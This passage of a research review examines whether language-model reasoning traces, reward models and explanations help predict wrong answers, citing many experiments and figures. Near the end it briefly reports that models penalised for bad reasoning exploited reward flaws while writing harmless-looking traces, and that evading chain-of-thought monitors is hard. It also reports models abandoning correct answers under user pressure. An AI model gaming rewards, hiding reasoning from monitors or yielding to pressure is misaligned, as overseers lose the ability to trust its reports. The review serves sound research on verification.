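The inserted statements don't affect whether an answer is right, so a judge should ignore them. But true statements at the start cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate to 18.4%. Since 44.8% of the answers were right, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected at least 98% of them. False statements lowered acceptance further for some judges, but adding more false statements had no consistent effect.

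Tu and colleagues interpret the effect of the inserted true statements as sensitivity to fluency. But the insertions also make parts of the reasoning irrelevant, and a judge might reasonably distrust a model that begins its reasoning about a pop music question with the boiling point of water. Real traces seldom contain such passages, so rejecting answers because of them would catch few real errors. Tu and colleagues report only overall acceptance rates, which don't show whether the judges became better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

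### Reward models

The judges so far had no special training for the task. Reward models are verifiers that developers train, usually to choose among a model's answers or to guide its training. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled right or wrong and gives each new solution one score. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step. When the labels record correctness, a reward model is an error predictor that receives the question and the written reasoning but not the generator's confidence. According to *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), earlier work found that training on step labels produced better results than training on outcomes alone.

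Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested which parts of the input affect a reward model's score. They removed the question, replaced it with a different one, changed its numbers, or cut steps from the solution, and measured how much the score changed. Removing the question generally changed the score least, while cutting the solution down to its final answer changed it most.

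They also used the scores to choose the best of several solutions. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Input to the reward model | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 66.5% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% | 66.1% |
| Solution with a different question | 24.0% | 65.4% |

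Without the question, the reward model kept 71% of its benefit for Llama and about 80% for Qwen. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it answers the question. Their conclusion is plausible, but a written solution usually repeats the question's numbers and often its wording, so deleting the question may remove little information. The drop after swapping in another question also doesn't necessarily show a flaw in the reward model, because a solution to one problem is wrong as an answer to another.

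Choosing among solutions to the same problem also understates how useful the question is for predicting errors in general. The candidates all answer one question, so its difficulty can't help rank them, but difficulty matters a great deal when deciding which of a thousand answers to different questions to check. The experiments included neither the generator's confidence nor agreement among the candidates, so they don't show whether reading the solutions improves on either.

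### What the response adds to the question and answer

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that written responses contain information about errors, in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether other models' answers were right, using roughly 10,000 labelled responses from each model to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. They trained one predictor only on responses from the model it would assess, and another, the generalized one, on responses from eight models.

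They then trained versions that received less information. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the errors of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,500 new questions.

| Input to the error predictor | Trained on Llama's responses | Trained on eight models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone predicts errors fairly well, because some subjects are harder for Llama than others. Including the chosen option adds 0.071 to 0.075, since the predictor can compare it with the knowledge stored in Qwen3-8B. The rest of the response adds a further 0.038 to 0.047. With this many test questions, gains of that size are unlikely to be sampling noise. The three versions of the predictor also had the same architecture and training settings, so this is a proper nested comparison of what the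 response adds to the question and answer.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a bare "4", so it may not come from following the argument. Length may also have contributed, since responses averaged 198 tokens but some mathematical ones exceeded 1,000, and the study didn't control for this. A trained predictor can learn what a phrase or length indicates about each model's accuracy, while an untrained judge has to guess. This may explain why seeing the full response helped here but hurt the performance of most judges in Tu and colleagues' experiments.

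The study compared the predictor with the generator's confidence, measured as the probability that the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its response was correct. For Llama 3 70B, confidence had an AUROC of only 0.584, compared with 0.849 for the generalized predictor. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-32B, at 0.861 for confidence and 0.877 for the generalized predictor, which had not trained on that model's responses. The study never gave the predictor the confidence score as an input, so it did not measure how much the response would add to a predictor that already had that score.

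Much of a verifier's value may come from knowing the subject. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict each other's errors and their own. Qwen, the stronger model on the test, predicted Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama predicted its own with an AUROC of 0.788. A strong verifier acts as a second classifier, like the neighbours in a trust score, and it might reveal many of the same errors by answering the question itself, without reading any reasoning.

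These predictors transferred better than most of those based on attributions. The generalized predictor reached 0.876 on the small model Phi-3-mini, which was absent from its training data, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi's own responses. A version trained on MMLU ranked errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 and 0.895). The MMLU-trained version had a calibration error of 10.5 percentage points, but recalibrating it on 5% of the new data reduced that to 3.1.

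### Running the reasoning as a program

A model can reach a wrong answer even when every calculation in its reasoning is correct. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K. Ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplies 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracts 3 and then 4, and multiplies the remaining 41 by 2 to get $82. All four equations are true, but the problem gives no reason to multiply 16 by 3, and the right answer is $18.

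Hegde studied LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old model that solved only 27.8% of the test problems. In 67.1% of its failures, the reasoning contained no false equation. A detector that checked the equations, the use of the question's numbers and the wording of the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.741. But it flagged only 12% of the failures in which the model correctly carried out a wrong plan, while it mistakenly flagged 18.3% of correct solutions.

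To catch such failures, Hegde turns the reasoning into a small program and tests it on a changed question. If the eggs sell for $5 instead of $2, the same steps give 41 × 5 = $205. When the model answered the changed question from scratch, it gave 450, so the test counts against the original reasoning. A match would have counted in its favour. The test requires only one more response from the model, and the correct answer doesn't have to be known.

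The test produced a result for 847 first attempts. It rejected 83.6% of the wrong solutions but also 45.5% of the correct ones, partly because the model also got most of the changed questions wrong. Used as a yes/no verdict, the test has an AUROC of 0.69. Solutions that passed were right 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% overall. Averaging the test result with the detector's score raised the AUROC from 0.740 for the detector alone to 0.773, although Hegde had looked at the test data when exploring how to weight the two.

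That increase is measured against another way of reading the reasoning. The study did not use confidence measures such as the model's token probabilities or agreement among its answers. Since the test requires one extra response, the natural control is to ask the original question again and see whether the answer changes. Both methods fail when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the repeated answer will not change and a program built from a consistent misreading will correctly predict the model's next wrong answer.

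### Checking one step at a time

A verifier could instead check whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it, but even a low false-alarm rate per step can lead it to flag many correct solutions. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with an illogical version. When asked about only that step, GPT-4.1 caught 82.7% of the replacements and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the original steps. If its false alarms were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one step in 79% of correct solutions of the typical length, 13 steps.

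When the judges read whole solutions, the false alarm rate was lower than that but still high. The three judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions and in 40% to 55% of the flawless ones. The gap between the two rates was 54 percentage points for o4-mini, the best judge, and 34 for GPT-4.1. These figures measure how well the judges detected faulty steps, not wrong answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces (2026)* found that 31.6% of correct answers to its hardest problems came with invalid reasoning.

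Balcan and colleagues mathematically analyse the trade-off between soundness errors (accepting a wrong step) and completeness errors (rejecting a right one). In their setting, a verifier judges a series of solutions and learns after each one where the first wrong step was. They prove the smallest number of mistakes that a learning method can guarantee under any given limit on soundness errors. In some of their examples, allowing one more soundness error avoids an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors, so a verifier that must never accept a wrong step may have to reject much good reasoning.

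The theory assumes that a verifier can check each step using the question and the preceding steps, and that at least one of the verifiers that could be learned always agrees with an expert. It doesn't require the steps to make progress towards an answer, so a solution could pass every check without solving the problem. The theory also doesn't use the generator's confidence. A verifier that met the assumptions would have little use for confidence, but the judges that Mittal and Arike tested are far from meeting them.

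Balcan and colleagues argue that rejecting correct reasoning often does little harm because the system can ask the generator to try again, but that depends on the generator. When Hegde's detector flagged a solution and the model tried again, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and replaced 74.6% of its right answers with wrong ones. At those rates, replacing flagged answers helps only if at least 86% of them are wrong. In this case 87.6% were wrong, and replacing all 540 produced a net gain of eight correct answers.

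## Must an explanation be faithful to reveal errors?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the prediction. If a verifier finds a false step in a model's reasoning, the answer may still be right, because it may not have depended on that step. An explanation can help reveal errors without being faithful, and faithfulness doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Four separate properties

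Suppose a model copies the answer to a multiplication problem from a hint in the question, then writes out a correct calculation that gives the same number. The calculation is valid, because each step follows from the question and the steps before it. It is also plausible, meaning that a reader would find it convincing. But it isn't faithful, because the model got the number from the hint. In the earlier problem about ducks, the model's reasoning was invalid, but it was faithful if multiplying 16 eggs by 3 really did lead the model to its answer of $82.

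A fourth property is whether explanations help predict errors. Assessing it requires error rates across many predictions, so a single explanation is not enough. Plausibility is a poor guide to it, since fluent traces led even strong judges to accept wrong answers.

The table gives a real case for each combination of faithfulness and predictive value.

| | Predicted errors | Did not predict errors |
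|---|---|---|
| Largely faithful | The source sentence's share of influence on a translation, which detected translations unrelated to the source | The concentration of saliency maps on the chest in radiographs, which mostly failed to separate right flags from wrong ones |
| Unfaithful, or unable to affect the answer | Rationales written after the answer, which were usually false when the answer was wrong | Traces imitating solutions to unrelated problems, which were invalid whether the answer was right or wrong |

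The rows are approximate, because no test establishes faithfulness conclusively. The radiograph maps passed a model-randomisation test, which checks that an explanation changes when the network's weights do, but an explanation can pass this test and still be misleading. A rationale written after the answer cannot have influenced it, though it might correctly describe what the model did. Of the four cases, only the radiograph study measured what the explanations added to confidence scores in predicting errors.

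### Faithful accounts of wrong answers

A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia might give that answer as confidently as it gives Paris for France. Faithful explanations of the two answers would also describe the same process, in which the model reads the country's name and retrieves the city it associates with it. A reader who knows Australia's capital could spot the mistake from the answer alone. A faithful explanation can reveal errors without outside knowledge only if the model works differently when it is wrong, as when a translation model ignores the source text.

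In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after flipping 10% of the training labels. For the images with flipped labels, they compared this network's attribution maps with those from a network that had learned the correct labels. On a scale of visual similarity where identical maps score 1, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for every attribution method. A network that has learned to call a particular bird a dog may still use the part of the image that shows the bird, so a map of the parts it used needn't reveal the mistake.

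Maps that look alike can still differ in ways that an error predictor might use. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to one trained on handwritten digits. Simple gradient maps from the two networks had a visual similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated.

The attributions did reveal one kind of fault. When the team placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, the network learned to recognise the backgrounds, and the attributions highlighted them. A developer could tell from this that the network is likely to fail on a bird in a bamboo forest. But the attributions would also highlight the background for a bird in the sky, which the network gets right. To predict individual errors, the developer would also need to know which background was highlighted.

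Some attribution methods failed a more basic test of faithfulness. Replacing the trained weights in a network's upper layers with random ones barely changed the maps produced by guided backpropagation and related methods. Such maps cannot reveal errors that arise in those layers.

### Rationales that invent evidence

In 2022, language models often wrote rationales that contradicted the text they were given. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested whether these flaws could help identify wrong answers. They mainly studied InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and gave it a few worked examples before each question. In some tests the model wrote the rationale before the answer, and in others after it.

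One set of questions used artificial passages. For example, a passage might state that Mary hangs out with Danielle, James hangs out with Thomas, Danielle is a student and Thomas is a plumber. The question is who hangs out with a student. A good rationale for "Mary" repeats two sentences from the passage. To justify "James", the model would have to invent a sentence, such as "Thomas is a student".

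Ye and Durrett checked whether each rationale was true to the passage and whether it supported the answer. They reported how often rationales failed each check and how often passing it coincided with a correct answer. The AUROCs below are calculated from those figures. The HotpotQA passages included deliberately misleading paragraphs.

| Questions and position of the rationale | False rationales | AUROC of falsehood | Rationales not supporting the answer | AUROC of lack of support |
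|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, before the answer | 27.2% | 0.63 | 35.2% | 0.67 |
| Artificial, after the answer | 48.4% | 0.90 | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, before the answer | 20.4% | 0.74 | 8.8% | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, after the answer | 30.8% | 0.76 | 18.0% | 0.65 |

On the artificial questions, rationales written after the answer predicted errors much better than those written before it, even though they could not have affected the answer. The answer was right 93% of the time when the later rationale was true and only 14% of the time when it was false. This is probably because rationales written afterwards almost always supported the answer. If the answer was wrong, no true sentences could support it, so the model made one up. Checking the rationale against the passage therefore in effect checked the answer, regardless of how the model had reached it. On HotpotQA, the order made little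 difference.

These checks relied on people or on fixed rules suited to the artificial passages. To automate them, Ye and Durrett measured the share of a rationale's words that also appeared in the source text, and added it as an input to a calibrator, a small model that adjusts confidence. On HotpotQA, with 64 labelled examples, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve rose from 64.4 for raw confidence to 68.8 with the calibrator. Raw confidence is a fair baseline because rescaling a single probability doesn't change the order of the answers.

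They also tested the calibrator on pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. With 128 labelled examples, adjusting the model's probabilities alone gave 65.4% accuracy, and adding the word overlap raised this to 68.5%. With 32 examples, the overlap brought no gain (64.2% against 64.4%). These figures measure the accuracy of corrected answers, not the prediction of errors, but they do compare probabilities alone with probabilities plus overlap, which later studies of reasoning often fail to do. The experiment did not control for simple features of the input, so some of the gain might have been possible without a rationale. The models are also long obsolete, and newer ones probably invent evidence from a short passage far less often.

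### Valid and invalid traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tested the link between reasoning and answers on artificial school mathematics problems, in which a program can check every step. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on problems requiring up to 15 operations, varying only the reasoning traces in the training data. They replaced each trace with one from an unrelated problem for some models, and shuffled the words in the first part of each trace for others. The table shows the share of problems that each model answered correctly.

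| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly without writing a single valid trace. But a model trained to answer directly did better, so the swapped traces evidently contributed nothing. Most of the familiar problems were short enough to solve without writing out the steps. On problems with 20 or more operations, the swapped-trace model scored little more than the 15% it would have got by always answering zero.

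The shuffled traces were also never valid, but they did improve accuracy. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces. A trace can therefore contribute to an answer even if no one could follow it as a derivation. For the models trained on swapped or shuffled traces, validity cannot predict errors, because every trace fails the check.

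Other features of an irrelevant trace, such as its length, might still help predict errors. In one version, the researchers matched each swapped trace to its new problem by number of operations. If the model learned to match them too, the length of its trace would indicate how hard the problem was. Accuracy in this version fell from at least 97% on problems with up to five operations to between 15% and 20% on those with 13 to 15. Based on the published counts, the number of operations alone would predict errors with an AUROC of about 0.91. A trace about the wrong problem could then predict errors well because its length would reflect difficulty, as trace length often does.

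For the model trained on correct traces, validity predicted errors well, as the following figures from the published counts show.

| Operations | Accuracy with a valid trace | Accuracy with an invalid trace | AUROC of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.5% | 40.8% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 96.0% | 31.6% | 0.87 |
| 23 | 93.7% | 31.8% | 0.81 |

On the hardest problems, 93.7% of wrong answers had invalid traces, compared with the 31.6% of correct answers mentioned earlier. The researchers warn that validity and correctness become less closely linked as problems get harder. That makes a correct answer weaker evidence of valid reasoning, but it doesn't make invalid reasoning a weaker sign of error. Many of the correct answers with invalid traces were also reached by luck. The arithmetic wraps around after 22, so only 23 values are possible, and in 353 of the 750 cases a wrong quantity happened to equal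 the right one or was later multiplied by zero.

The check would not help a user, though, because it requires knowing how all the quantities in the problem depend on one another, and anyone who knows that can calculate the answer. The researchers also did not compare validity with the model's confidence.

### Traces that disagree with the answer

A trace may also end with one answer while the model gives another. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, produced such cases by putting models under social pressure. After each question, they challenged the model eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. In one case, Qwen3-32B's trace concluded that option C was correct, but the model then answered D.

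With reasoning mode on, when the model first changed a right answer to a wrong one, its trace still supported the right answer in 50.7% of cases on general knowledge questions and 50.0% on a harder test. With reasoning mode off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. Traces that still supported the right answer were unfaithful, because the model's answer didn't follow from them, but the mismatch can reveal the error. In the other cases, about half with reasoning mode on, the trace didn't support the right answer, so comparing it with the model's answer will often give no warning.

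The figures count only answers that had become wrong, so they don't show how often a disagreement means an error. Another experiment suggests that it often doesn't. Li and colleagues asked the model to rewrite its answer to match its trace whenever the two differed. On general knowledge questions, this turned right answers into wrong ones in 56% of those cases and corrected wrong answers in only 13%. If the original answers were right in at least 56% of these cases, fewer than half of the disagreements marked an error. Li and colleagues blame the user's suggestions, which end up in the trace alongside the right option. A simpler explanation for some of the new errors may be that a model can also reach a right answer after a wrong trace.

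Confidence might reveal the same errors. When a correct trace preceded a wrong answer, Li and colleagues measured the model's probabilities just before it would name an option. The correct option averaged 0.82, which leaves at most 0.18 on average for the wrong option the model chose. A low probability for the chosen option could have flagged many of these answers without anyone reading the trace.

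### How faithful traces relate to errors

Researchers disagree about how to test whether a trace is faithful. A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and counts a trace as unfaithful if the model switches to B without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that at least 80% of traces from three small models failed this test. But when they replaced the failed traces with an ellipsis, the answer changed in up to 60% of cases, depending on the model and hint, which suggests that the model had been using the trace. They argue that a trace which omits the hint may be incomplete instead of unfaithful. In support, they report that Gemma 3 mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time, although extra attempts hardly helped with less obvious hints.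 Their automatic judge was poor at recognising mentions, but the results held when they kept only traces containing none of the hint's words. The same objection applies to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which validates its measures against whether traces mention a hint. Examining the model's internals doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal concepts active when a model answers directly with those active after a trace. When the overlap was high, the shared concepts were only 8% more likely than the baseline to strongly affect the answer.

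Whether faithfulness predicts errors seems to depend on the test used. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled more than 1,000 traces from four language models. Answers were right 76% of the time when the experts judged the trace faithful and 48% when they judged it unfaithful. Knowing the label removes about 0.057 bits, or 6%, of the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong. But the experts could see only the text and looked for signs such as skipped steps and contradictions, so their labels may reflect the quality of the reasoning more than its role in producing the answer. The traces also came from four subjects, and pooling them may account for part of the association.

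Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) got a different result in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, using a measure based on the model's own probabilities. For each step and for the answer, they identified the earlier steps that logically support it, then measured how much the model's prediction also depended on other steps. They treated this extra dependence as unfaithfulness. More unfaithful answers were consistently more uncertain, but the relation to correctness was weak or inconsistent. This is discouraging for error prediction, because a signal that mainly tracks uncertainty would probably overlap with confidence.

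### The case for faithfulness

The best argument for faithfulness is that a signal that measures the actual cause of errors should last longer when conditions change than one that only happens to correlate with them. For instance, a translation that ignores its source will probably be wrong in any subject. If wrong answers happen to contain more hedging words on one test, a new subject or a new round of training could remove that association.

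Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide the most direct support. They looked for internal variables that play a causal role in a model's answers, then predicted correctness by checking either whether the model had computed those variables or what values they took. For example, a model might have to represent France before it can name the capital of the country where the Louvre stands. In tasks that included symbol manipulation, factual recall and instruction following, both methods predicted correctness on unfamiliar data better than features chosen without regard to cause did. These features are internal states rather than explanations a user would see, so the result supports the principle more than any particular kind of explanation.

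Other evidence on new data is less favourable. The attribution graphs of Zhao and colleagues also trace internal causes, but a classifier trained on graphs from arithmetic did worse than the best confidence score on school problems. The predictors of Xiao and colleagues learned from written responses whose faithfulness nobody had tested, yet they transferred well to new questions and even to a new model. Transfer may vary because errors have different causes on different tasks, and a signal may measure only one of them.

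Training can also weaken the connection between a trace and its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 tasks and rewarded only right answers. To measure whether a model used its trace, they cut the trace off at each point and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed. Training reduced this causal importance on 19 tasks. They also removed the answer from each trace and asked another model to infer it, with and without the question. On 17 tasks, the two replies matched less often after training. If an answer no longer depends on its trace, there is less reason to expect a wrong answer to come with a flawed trace.

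Both measures rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up very low, models trained to answer directly did about as well, so the reasoning may not have been necessary. Work cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* is consistent with this. Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require written reasoning. Baker and colleagues found that penalising bad reasoning during training led models to exploit flaws in their reward while writing harmless-looking traces. An error predictor that relies on visible signs of error could fail in the same way if developers trained models against it.

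Yu and colleagues added rewards for both properties, which restored them without reducing accuracy. Using a few good example traces before the main training also helped. They did not test whether the improved traces were better at revealing errors.

The closest evidence comes from CoRA, a training method from Xiong and colleagues that rewards reasoning for supporting the answer. Surface features of the reasoning traces predicted errors better after CoRA than after training for right answers alone in eight of nine combinations of model and subject. Most of the differences were small, and support for an answer isn't the same as faithfulness. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without a reward for the reasoning's causal importance to the answer, then compare how much the traces improve error prediction over confidence scores alone on new tasks.
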